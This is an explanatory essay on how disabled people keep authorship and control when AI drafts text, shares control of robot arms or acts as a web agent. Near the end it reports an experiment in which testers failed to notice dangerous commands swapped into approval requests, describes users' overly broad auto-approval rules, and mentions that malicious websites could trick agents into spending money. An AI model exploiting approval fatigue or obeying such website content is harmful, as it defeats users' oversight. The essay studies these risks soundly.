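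In 1993, Wheeler and colleagues tested facilitated communication with 12 autistic people whom their programme considered its most competent users of the method. The pairs gave correct answers only when the facilitator had seen the same picture as the autistic person. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture. *Facilitated Communication and Authorship* (2014), a research review by Schlosser and colleagues, concluded that facilitators authored the messages.

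Most facilitators were sincere. They guided the typing with small, unconscious movements, much as people at a Ouija board push the pointer without meaning to. Defenders of the method argued that testing made disabled people anxious or damaged their trust in the facilitator. Anxiety could explain a blank or wrong answer, but not how someone typed the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association warned against attributing such messages to the disabled person. The method had also deprived people of the chance to learn forms of AAC that they could have used themselves.

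Facilitated communication shows that fluent, moving text is no evidence of who wrote it. This matters more with language models, which can turn almost any input into a sensible sentence. If a child selects "home" and "Sunday" at random, a keyword system will still produce a sentence that a parent could take for a wish. The facilitators were sincere, which shows that people can be badly wrong about where words come from. Weinberg's control ratings are useful, but they measure only how much control he felt he had.

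The comparison would be unfair to most of the people in this section. Smith, Waller and Weinberg make their own selections without anyone holding their arm, and they can say in their own words that a draft is wrong. Software can also record which words the user typed and which the model added, which nobody could do when two people's hands were on one keyboard. A model cannot supply a fact it has no access to, except by guessing.

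The danger of mistaking the model's words for the person's is greatest when someone can give only a faint or ambiguous signal, such as a glance, and the model uses the conversation and a profile to supply a complete answer. Relatives could then hear years of warm, characteristic replies that would have sounded much the same whatever the person wanted. Before relying on those replies for an important decision, supporters should check that the person can use the system to say something the model could not have guessed. This check adapts the message-passing test to software. Supporters should also keep a simple yes-or-no signal that bypasses the model. It would be a mistake to demand such proof from every AAC user, because many already meet strangers who doubt that they can speak for themselves.

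## How much control do people want over an assistive robot?

When a person steers a robot arm towards a cup, the person and the machine can both be moving the arm at once. This arrangement, called shared autonomy, combines the user's commands with commands the machine computes. The person may therefore have nothing to check beforehand, unlike someone approving a drafted sentence.

People put up with sharing control with a robot because steering an arm alone is slow. A gripper can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but a joystick has only two or three axes, so the user must keep switching which movements it controls. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites a finding that this switching takes 17.4% of the time spent on a task. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), an experienced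 user of such an arm said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes.

### Blending two commands

Many systems combine the two commands as a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The weight α (alpha) ranges from 0, where only the user steers, to 1, where only the software does. Suppose a bowl is straight ahead of the gripper and a mug is to its right. The user wants the bowl and uses the joystick to move the gripper forward at 10 centimetres a second. The software wrongly infers that the user wants the mug, so its command is 10 centimetres a second to the right. Written as (right, forward), the user's command is (0, 10) and the software's is (10, 0). At α = 0.5 the output is (5, 5), so the gripper moves diagonally and heads for neither object. At α = 0.25 the output is (2.5, 7.5), which is mostly forward.

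*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) measures the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the user's command and the motion the arm executes. In this example, its tangent is the rightward part of the output divided by the forward part. At α = 0.5 that is 5/5, which gives 45 degrees. The angle is about 18 degrees at α = 0.25, about 72 at 0.75, and 90 at 1. If the software had correctly inferred the bowl, the angle would be zero at every α, so α alone doesn't show how far the arm departs from the user's command.

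Averaging two sensible plans can also produce a bad one, as when the robot steers left around a vase, the user steers right, and the blend goes into the vase. Zhou, Yang and colleagues acknowledge in *SAPS* (2026) that their own system has this danger, and most designs vary α to limit such conflicts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), Gopinath, Jain and Argall keep α at zero until the software is fairly confident which object the user wants, then let it rise to a ceiling. One rule that Zhou and colleagues tested sets α close to 1 when the two commands agree, to 0.5 when they are at right angles, and close to 0 when the user pushes the opposite way. Under another, called takeover, any push by the user sets α to 0.

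What happens when the user lets go may matter as much as the formula. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built, the robot takes full control and continues the task. The arm that Collier and colleagues used moves only while the user is pushing the joystick, even at α = 1, so letting go stops it. Someone whose hand tires easily may let go only to rest, and in the first system that would hand the task over to the robot.

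### The feeling of control

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. A leading explanation, the comparator model, is that people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they observe. If you push a joystick forward and a robotic arm moves forward, you feel that you moved it. If the arm veers noticeably to the right, that feeling weakens.

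Researchers measure this experience in two main ways. Questionnaires ask for a considered judgement. Collier and colleagues, for example, had people rate four statements from 1 to 5, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." In the other method, a participant presses a button, something happens a moment later, and the participant estimates the delay. People tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the event, an effect called intentional binding, so a short estimate counts as indirect evidence of felt agency. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, note that recent work questions whether such indirect measures predict anything that matters to users.

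Neither method works well during a meal, because someone has to interrupt the meal to ask. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest the disagreement angle as a stand-in that software could compute continuously. In their data, larger angles went with lower agency scores. But the angle compares the arm's movement with the user's command, which may differ from what the user wants. If a tremor pushes the joystick sideways and the software corrects it, the angle is large even though the arm goes where the user intended.

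People can also misjudge how much control they have, like the facilitators who typed other people's messages without knowing it. Sense of agency is therefore only one of several measures of authorship.

### What disabled users preferred

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm to fetch six objects from two shelves, in weekly sessions over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to manual or automatic control. Manual users moved and turned the gripper with separate commands, such as "left" or "roll". Automatic users clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm moved to it and grasped it.

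The automatic group needed fewer commands but was no happier. On a questionnaire about the device's effect on their lives, scored from −3 to +3, automatic users averaged 2.00 and manual users 2.19. Chance could easily explain a gap that small between groups of this size, and automatic users scored higher on the part about self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70). The later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), draws the safer conclusion that automation significantly reduced effort without raising satisfaction to match. By the end, manual users had improved enough with practice that both groups took about the same time.

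In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while among manual users the link was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a robot's. This rests on a handful of people per group, but it makes sense, because manual users can try a different approach after a failed grasp, while automatic users can only click again. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the automation and also liked being in charge. None tried both modes, so the study cannot show which they would have chosen.

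Bhattacharjee and colleagues had ten wheelchair users aged 28 to 57 compare versions of a robot that fed them pieces of fruit with a fork. In the least automated version, the user picked a fruit, then chose whether the fork should go in straight or tilted, how it should approach the mouth, and when. The other versions each automated one of the last three choices. Participants found the least automated version more work than a fully automatic one they had tried earlier, but they showed no significant preference in their ratings for automating any of the choices. Neither did eight more people who watched videos online. Ten people are too few to prove indifference, and the participants had little to gain from automating a single choice because it hardly reduced the effort.

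Participants' comments were more definite than their ratings. One participant with quadriplegia disliked going step by step, and wanted to give one command and then "the robot to decide everything else", except for the speed. Another favoured automation unless something went wrong, in which case the robot should ask how to proceed. On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time. Those with the most limited movement gave the robot significantly higher scores on questions about control, effort and daily use. They did so across the different versions, so they may have had more use for a feeding robot of any kind rather than a preference for more automation.

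In all of these versions, the robot steered the fork and the user's control consisted of answering questions. People have preferences about which fruit comes next, and the speed of a fork approaching their face affects their comfort and safety, but few would care about the angle at which the fork enters a strawberry.

Gopinath and colleagues let users choose how much help they got. Four people with spinal cord injuries and 13 without tried steering the robot unaided and with three fixed levels of assistance, then told an operator "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied. They did this for two tasks, or 34 rounds in all. In seven rounds, people settled on a level that was clearly slower than the maximum assistance they had already tried, and in 14 they chose one that required more joystick switching. Some people evidently gave up speed or ease to keep more control, but in most rounds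 the level they chose was not clearly slower.

When participants adjusted the settings again for the second task, the injured ones on average asked for more assistance and the uninjured ones asked for less, even though the uninjured group then performed worse. Four people are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason to be wary of asking healthy students how much help a paralysed person wants, since a student may enjoy the challenge of steering and doesn't need the robot to eat.

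Even the studies with disabled users covered only part of that population. All four injured participants in Gopinath's study were men, as were eight of the ten people fed by the robot. Kim and colleagues required a minimum score on a cognitive test, which excluded many people with cognitive disabilities.

### What happens to agency as automation increases

Collier and colleagues recruited 24 people from a general participant pool at their university, more than half of them aged 18 to 24. Participants steered an arm towards a small can at five levels of α without being told the level. As α rose, the arm took a more direct path, but participants felt less in control, scoring lower on all four agency statements. In some trials with high α, though, the path was close to ideal and the agency score was still above neutral.

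The participants then got a dial for setting α themselves while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. They turned it to zero in only 4.7% of 192 trials, which suggests that they wanted more than just to feel in control. In about 20% of trials, the average setting was around 1. In just over half, it was at or near 0.5, but the dial always started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't move it after the task began. The settings near 0.5 therefore reflect the default as much as people's preferences. An agent that starts with moderate independence may well keep it because its user is too busy to change the setting.

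Yang, Patel and colleagues used a survey to study whether it matters who is in control when the user isn't. Their 21 participants, recruited at an American university and all aged 18 to 34, read about four household robots and rated how much agency they would feel with each. In the statistical model the researchers built from the answers, the baseline rating is 3.365 on a five-point scale. The rating falls by 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and by 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. If both are true, both reductions apply, but 0.980 is added back.

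| Robot | Calculation | Predicted agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| It acts autonomously, as the user taught it | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| It acts autonomously, as the manufacturer programmed it | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| A remote professional steers it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

The 0.980 means that once somebody else is in charge, it makes little difference whether they steer the robot or leave it to run. Although the robot taught by its user and the manufacturer's robot both work without supervision, the user-taught one scores higher because it avoids the large deduction for a third party. Teaching a robot is the physical equivalent of giving a standing instruction. If the user trusts the third party, the model adds 1.250, which raises the remotely steered robot to 2.6, about level with the one the user taught. This fits the experience of personal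 assistance, in which disabled people choose who helps them.

Teaching a robot preserved more agency than the other ways of giving up the controls, but not a lot, since the predicted 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. The figures need some caution because participants read descriptions of the robots and did not use them. Those descriptions differed in more than the table shows. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, while the manufacturer's robot might start chores without a command. Some of the difference in agency may therefore come from being able to step in.

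Participants' preferences changed with the risk of the task. For watering plants or fetching the mail, they mostly wanted a robot that worked by itself, whether they or the manufacturer had programmed it. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer-programmed robot last. Someone who cannot steer well, or is in pain after an operation, may not be able to act on that preference. Neither this survey nor Collier's experiment set out to recruit disabled people, and both teams call for studies that do.

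Language models make it easier for a user to teach a robot. FEAST, a feeding robot described in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), lets people say or type how it should behave, and GPT-4o turns the request into changes to the robot's program. Users can also create their own gestures for controlling it. Someone could presumably tell such a robot once to wait whenever they are talking, instead of repeating the instruction at every bite. They would still need a way to check that the changes to the program matched what they meant.

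### Robots at home

Recent trials outside the laboratory have been small, but they show problems that simple laboratory tasks do not. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), six people with motor impairments used a feeding arm to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them, Jonathan Ko, a community researcher and co-author of the study, then used it at home for ten meals over five days. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) concludes that things will go wrong in use and that users can recover if they can vary how much the robot does by itself, which would make manual control useful even to people who would rather not use it.

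*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a twelve-day study in the home of a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia. He drove a wheeled robot with an arm by wearing sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms. When he sent the robot to another room, it followed a computed route only while he signalled it to move. If he and the planner steered in different directions, his steering took priority. Without help, he took 738 seconds to reach the kitchen and pick up an energy drink. With help navigating and lining up the arm, he averaged 517 seconds, 30% less.

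That comparison is based on one trial without help and two with it, and the researchers introduced the help late in the study, when he had more practice. He sometimes did as well alone when objects were close by. The help could also slow him down, as when the software misidentified a two-coloured cup as its lid. He learned to ask for the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup". By the last day, he rated the assisted version easier to use than steering alone and about equally demanding. He suggested one of the tasks himself, photographing his aquarium, which isn't on any standard list of daily living skills.

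Zhou and colleagues found the opposite preference in a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, whom they also tested at home. Their system blends joystick commands with those of π0.5, a 2025 model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first tested it with people without disabilities. With a real robot arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and people steering alone in 34.5%, while the three ways of sharing control succeeded in 64% to 77%. None of the 13 participants ranked steering alone as their first choice.

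The man with quadriplegia disliked sharing control, although it cut his task times with the real arm by 15.5% with no loss of success. He rated it more demanding, at 37 to 44 on a 100-point workload scale compared with 27.5 for steering alone. The researchers suggest that he preferred steering alone because he was a very experienced robot user. They had given him no training with the blended system and did not tell him which rule was in force. If the comparator model is right, an expert would find shared control especially irritating because he knows exactly what the arm should do when he pushes the joystick. The two men's ages, injuries and years since injury match so closely that they may be the same person, tested about a year apart. If so, he liked one kind of help and disliked another, so his preferences can't be described simply as wanting more control or less.

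Other disabled people have welcomed automation more readily. In *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, 11 people with ALS had a robotic arm serve a drink, hand over a phone and scratch an itch. Most found its automatic actions pleasant and felt safe, but participants disagreed about its speed and whether they would prefer help from a person. ALS is progressive, so a level of help that feels excessive now may be too little within months, and the setting needs to be easy to change.

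Someone who wants to put in less effort than a robot requires can also ask another person for help. Wheelchair users in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* said they might try the arm first when alone, but might leave urgent tasks to a caregiver. They generally thought a robot was unsuitable for personal care or close physical contact. By contrast, the people with ALS in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* wanted the arm for scratching, wiping away saliva and putting on their glasses, and 71% later used it several times a day. Part of the difference is that bathing someone is much harder for a robot than scratching an itch. But for small, private and frequent tasks, even a clumsy arm can give a person more control than a skilled carer, because the person doesn't have to ask anyone for help.

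## When should an agent stop and ask?

One wheelchair user wanted a feeding robot to decide everything except its speed. Few people could list their exceptions so neatly for a weekly shop or a benefits form, so an agent has to work out which choices to ask them about. Asking takes the user's time and effort, but if the agent guesses instead, it may be wrong.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed using expected utility to decide whether an agent should act, ask or do nothing, weighting how good or bad each outcome would be by how likely it is. LookOut, Horvitz's test system at Microsoft, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

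### Weighing a question against a mistake

An agent that already has an instruction to carry out faces a simpler choice, between asking and guessing. Let p be the chance that the agent's pick is the one the user would have made, L the loss from a wrong pick, and c the cost of answering a question. An agent that guesses is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. An agent that asks gets the right answer but costs the user c every time. It should therefore ask when

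(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as asking when p is below 1 − c/L.

Asking and a wrong pick can both be measured in seconds if L is the time the user would give up to avoid a wrong pick. Suppose a shopper who answers by voice needs 20 seconds to hear and answer a question, and would give up 400 seconds to avoid the wrong item. Then 1 − 20/400 is 0.95, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. For a switch user who needs 90 seconds to answer and would give up only 150 to avoid a mistake, 1 − 90/150 is 0.40, so the agent should ask only when it is less than 40% sure. If it is 50% sure, the expected loss from guessing is 75 seconds, which is less than the 90 seconds needed to answer, so the agent should guess.

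In the sparkling-water case, an agent with no information about the shopper's taste has a one-in-three chance of picking the right flavour. It should ask the voice user, who would lose 267 seconds on average if it guessed. It should also ask the switch user, though the benefit is small, since the expected loss from guessing is 100 seconds and asking takes 90.

People who find it hardest to answer get the fewest questions, which seems unfair to the switch user. But asking them more often would only take more of their time, so it is better to make the question quicker to answer. If the agent offered the three flavours as large buttons, and the switch user could answer in 15 seconds, the threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, and the more accessible question would be worth asking more often.

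### When choosing matters in itself

So far the rule treats an answer purely as information, so an agent that could predict the user perfectly would never ask. That would put it in the position of the sister who buys the right winter coat every year without asking. To allow for this, let a be the worth to the user of having made the choice, apart from what they end up with. The agent should then ask when

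(1 − p)L + a > c

If choosing is worth 30 seconds to the voice user, the agent should ask even when it is certain of its prediction (p = 1), because answering takes only 20 seconds. For the switch user, the same 30 seconds would raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60.

The value of *a* will differ between choices. Someone may enjoy picking clothes and hate comparing insurance. The value can also be negative, as it presumably was for the heart failure patients who preferred to have a surrogate decide.

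A designer could justify any number of questions, or none, by choosing a suitable value for a, which is a good reason for the user to set it. An agent's maker may be tempted to set it at zero, because questions slow down tasks and make the product look less capable. A support worker might set it too high, and have the user practise making choices when they would rather eat lunch. The agent could try to learn a from which questions the user skips, but a switch user may skip a question about clothes because answering is tiring, even if they care a great deal about what they wear.

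Few people could give a value for *a* in seconds, but they could answer a plain question about a kind of choice, such as "Would you want to pick your own clothes even if I would pick the same ones?" People who have rarely been allowed to choose may not know yet, so the agent should make the answer easy to change.

### Numbers the agent has to guess

The rule works only if p is reliable. A well-calibrated agent is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An agent that reports 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time would not ask the voice user, even though the expected loss from not asking is 80 seconds and a question would take only 20.

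The agent may know even less about L. Suppose the wrong flavour would mildly annoy most shoppers for 30 seconds, but one in fifty has an allergy and would lose about four hours. The average loss is then over 300 seconds, roughly ten times the typical loss. An agent that assumed the typical loss would seldom ask, and would occasionally make someone ill. Here the most useful question is about allergies, and the agent needs to ask it only once.

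More recent work uses language models to estimate these quantities during a task. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. It then simulates answers to several candidate questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. The expected improvement from a question is its value of information, and the agent asks the most valuable question only if that value outweighs the effort of answering.

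The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's reported confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues call such thresholds brittle. In the formula, the right threshold depends on c and L, so no single number suits both the voice user and the switch user. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. The tasks included choosing flights and shopping from deliberately vague requests.

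A question can also reduce the agent's uncertainty without being useful. An agent might wonder whether the sparkling water is for a party, but if it would buy the same bottle either way, it has no reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the paper's method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, the paper's method roughly matched an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

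Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users set how much of a burden a question counts as. In one test, a reply counted as no burden until it reached 50 words. Someone who types eight words a minute would need more than six minutes to write that much, so a setting that suits one person can be unreasonable for another. All the users in these tests were simulated, so nobody had to type the replies.

More reasoning did not make ordinary models ask more questions. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low, and other reasoning models were similar. The extra reasoning seemed to go into composing a better answer rather than deciding whether to check what the user meant.

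### An agent that pauses

After their field study with blind users, Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that runs a series of checks at each step of a task instead of calculating p, L or c. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Morae first looks for critical actions, which are steps that carry out the user's stated preferences or reveal details needed to tell whether a choice exists. Sorting the waters by price is a critical action because the agent cannot see the three-way tie beforehand. If the agent stopped earlier, it would interrupt the shopper with a question that neither of them could answer properly.

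The model then generates questions about the request and the page, such as whether several products fit equally well, whether the user left out a date or quantity, and what "best" means here. It answers each question with "yes," "no," "unanswerable," or "not important," and any "yes" counts as an ambiguity. Morae also checks whether it has gathered enough details for the user to make an informed choice.

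Morae uses the results to choose one of four actions. If a critical action is unfinished, it carries it out. If there is an ambiguity, it pauses if it has the details and looks for them if it doesn't. If there is no ambiguity, it continues. In the sparkling-water case, it would sort the results, collect the flavours and ratings, and stop for the shopper to choose.

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive tone and builds a small form for that choice. The form might have radio buttons for choosing a flavour or a text box for a meeting time, with headings that a screen-reader user can jump between. Someone who asks for the fastest flight without giving a date gets one form asking for the date, ticket type and travel class, so they don't have to remember everything the airline requires. The form also states any values the website has already filled in.

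Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from their field study, half of which needed a pause. They counted a pause as correct only if it came at the exact step where human annotators thought the agent should stop. They compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and with GPT-4o simply instructed to pause when a preference was unclear.

| Measure | Morae | Operator | Instructed GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
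| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% | 18.0% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% | 33.1% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% | 25.5% |
| Precision (share of pauses that were correct) | 59.7% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Recall (share of needed pauses it made) | 69.8% | 59.1% | 18.6% |

Morae did better than Operator on tasks where the user had a choice to make and worse on tasks where there was none. Their overall scores are close partly because the test weighted both kinds of task equally. The test may also have favoured Morae, because Morae's designers had developed it on other requests from the same four people. Operator could lose points for pausing one step away from where the annotators preferred, even if a user would have found its question well timed.

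Whether Morae's pauses are worthwhile depends on the user. Its precision means that about two in five came too early or were unnecessary. Suppose each needed pause settles a choice among three equally likely options. Each then saves the voice user about 247 seconds, because a guess would lose them 267 seconds on average and answering takes 20. A needless pause wastes 20 seconds, so five pauses, three of them needed, save about 700 seconds. For the switch user, a needed pause saves only 10 seconds and a needless one wastes 90, so the same five pauses lose 150 seconds. The switch user would come out ahead only if making each of the three choices themselves were worth more than 50 seconds to them.

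Ten blind or low-vision people then tried three agents on Target's website, Google Calendar and Google Docs. With Morae, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 2.98 using Operator and 1.92 using the fully automatic agent from the field study. They also completed an average of 5.5 of the nine tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. But Morae took 129 seconds per task, compared with 87 for Operator. Over nine tasks, that added more than six minutes for about one more choice that matched participants' preferences.

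All ten participants preferred Morae despite the tradeoff. They rated their control over choices at 6.7 out of 7, which suggests that they valued being asked as well as getting the right item. But they tried the new tool for only two hours, and might have less patience with it after dozens of grocery orders.

### When approval becomes a reflex

People who get too many questions stop reading them. The best figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask permission by default before running commands. Its maker, Anthropic, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

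Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw the text of one approval request change, partway through a coding session, to describe a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", and a refusal rate of one in seven hardly seems like meaningful control.

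Before asking a question, an agent should consider whether the question will make the user less attentive to later ones. If an agent asks a blind shopper, who cannot easily skim the requests, to approve every click, the shopper may be too bored to notice when it asks about a non-refundable ticket.

People seem to pay more attention when there is something to decide. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Users may dislike the approach a plan describes, whereas a request to run a command mostly prompts them to say "yes". Morae's forms also require a decision, because users can't answer "lemon, peach or plain?" with "yes". A form with lemon already selected would lose much of that advantage.

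Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, far more than the testers did. An agent for disabled users could use such a check to ask fewer safety questions. But it would still need to ask about preferences, because the check wouldn't catch a safe choice that the user didn't want, such as peach instead of lemon.

### Asking fewer questions

Batching puts several questions into one interruption. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends grouping imminent risky actions into one confirmation and leaving out later steps that are still unclear. Morae's flight form similarly groups preferences. A batch works well if the user can move around it freely, for example by jumping between headings with a screen reader. For someone with a cognitive disability, one short question at a time may be easier, even if it means more interruptions.

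A standing instruction can save far more effort. Suppose the switch user spends 180 seconds telling the agent to buy lemon water if there is any and plain otherwise. Over a year of weekly orders, that is about 3.5 seconds per order. Answering a question each time would take the user 90 seconds, and letting the agent guess with 50% accuracy would take 75 seconds on average. For people who find answering slow, a few good rules can give more control than frequent questions or clever guesses.

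But people under pressure to stop the interruptions may write poor rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking permission. Most of these users had made the rule so broad that it allowed practically anything. A tired shopper could likewise tell an agent to "just buy whatever", which would be a valid instruction but would leave nearly all the choices to the agent.

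An agent could suggest narrow rules at convenient moments. After the shopper has picked lemon three times, it could ask whether to buy lemon from now on, up to what price, and what to do if the store has run out. It should adopt the rule only if the shopper agrees, because otherwise it is guessing from past orders. The shopper also needs a list of current rules that they can hear or read, and an easy way to cancel any of them.

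Users can also control how readily the agent asks. LookOut let people enter their own utilities for each outcome or set the probabilities at which it would ask or act. Most people would find it easier to choose between "ask me more" and "ask me less", perhaps with separate settings for food, money and messages. One of Morae's testers was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested letting each person decide. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step for how much it needs a pause. The agent would pause when the score passed a threshold that depends on the user and the situation, so a payment page would be more likely to trigger a pause than scrolling.

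Such settings need sensible defaults, because many people will leave them alone, as often happened with the robot arm's assistance dial.

### Searching first and asking early

Some questions are unnecessary because the answer is already in the user's records. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for missing information, work on other parts of its task, or queue a question. If it finds the answer while the question is waiting, it withdraws the question.

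Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better for the agent to ask the user. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user's shoe size is somewhere in their old emails, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the size is less likely to be in the emails, so the second search has a 21% chance. If that fails too, the third has a 14% chance.

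An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. This helps a switch user, who could answer a question about delivery times while the agent is still comparing prices. In 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' scheduling method reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model counts interrupting the person separately from having them answer, so a question the agent withdraws still adds to the total. For example, the question may already have cut off a blind user's screen reader mid-sentence.

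In the model, a successful search always finds the correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for a fact such as a shoe size, but less so for a preference. Searching also gives the user no part in the choice, even if they wanted to make it.

The agent can't ask every question early, because it may discover a choice only during the task, as with the three waters. The timing of an interruption also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey in which people's results on a task depended on when they were interrupted. Horvitz found that users spent longer on long emails before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those emails.

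LookOut also withdrew a question if nobody answered, but waited longer if it heard the user say "hmm". A time limit based on other people's speed would exclude a switch user who needs 90 seconds to answer, and if the agent then acted on its own choice, it would be treating the user's slowness as consent.

### What commercial agents ask about

Commercial agents mostly stop to ask when an action could do harm. The companies list kinds of harmful action and either require the user's approval for them or prohibit the agent from taking them. The table compares OpenAI's advice to developers with the rules for two browser agents in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

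| Action | OpenAI's advice to developers | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Ask immediately before | Agent may not do it | May ask the user to take over |
| Sending a message | Ask immediately before | Depends on the user's settings | Aims to ask first |
| Deleting data | Ask immediately before | Agent may not delete permanently | Aims to ask before changing data |
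| Entering sensitive information | Ask first, unless the user has already approved that exact use | Always needs permission | Aims to ask before opening sites with very sensitive financial or health data |

Under the asking rule, these policies assign a large L to whole categories of action and ignore p and c. That is sensible for a company that knows little about the individual, because a mistaken payment or a leaked medical record would be bad for almost anyone. But none of the three lists covers choosing between equally cheap products. OpenAI's guide recommends that developers give the agent a way to ask clarifying questions when it is "blocked on human input", but a tie between three waters doesn't block an agent, because it can take the top one.

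OpenAI also advises agents to do as much as they safely can before asking for confirmation, which avoids pointless early questions and lets the user approve a specific action. By then, however, an agent buying sparkling water has already picked the flavour. The agent can follow this advice and still leave that choice to the shopper if it treats preference questions separately from confirmations. It would ask which flavour to buy when it finds several that fit the request equally well, then ask for approval at checkout.

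Claude in Chrome can show the user a plan before it starts, listing the websites it will visit and its general approach. In another mode, an automatic check allows safe actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes this automatic approval as on by default. The plan gives people a chance to object, but it comes before the search, so it can't cover a tie the agent hasn't found yet.

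These products also let users give a kind of standing instruction. Users of Claude in Chrome can always allow actions on a particular website, and users of OpenAI's Codex can do the same for particular apps. Users can withdraw either permission later. These settings determine where the agent may act, but not what it should choose there. If a shopper always allows a supermarket's website, the agent will ask fewer questions about flavours, even though the shopper has not told it anything about them.

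Some of the requests add little to the user's control. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing the web. There may be good security reasons for this, but someone who has just told the agent to find a train obviously wants it to look. Under the asking rule, p is close to 1, so the user mainly learns to say yes.

Requiring the user to take over can be worse than asking too often. Google's agent may hand back control for payments, creating an account and accepting terms of service. Someone who sees the page and uses a mouse can finish in a few seconds. A blind user may land on a badly labelled checkout page, and a switch user may face several minutes of scanning. Avoiding that page may have been why they wanted an agent. Claude in Chrome's ban on purchases leaves these users with the same work. The companies have reason to be careful,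 because a malicious website could trick an agent into spending money. But a user could approve a payment just as deliberately in an accessible form that states the item, price and seller, and then let the agent press the button.

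## When is being able to undo an action enough?

An agent doesn't have to ask about everything if its user can reverse what it does. For a switch user who needs 90 seconds to answer a question, occasionally removing a bottle of the wrong flavour from the shopping basket may be less work than choosing a flavour every week. But undoing only helps if the user notices the mistake in time, and some actions can't be undone.

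### The web standard

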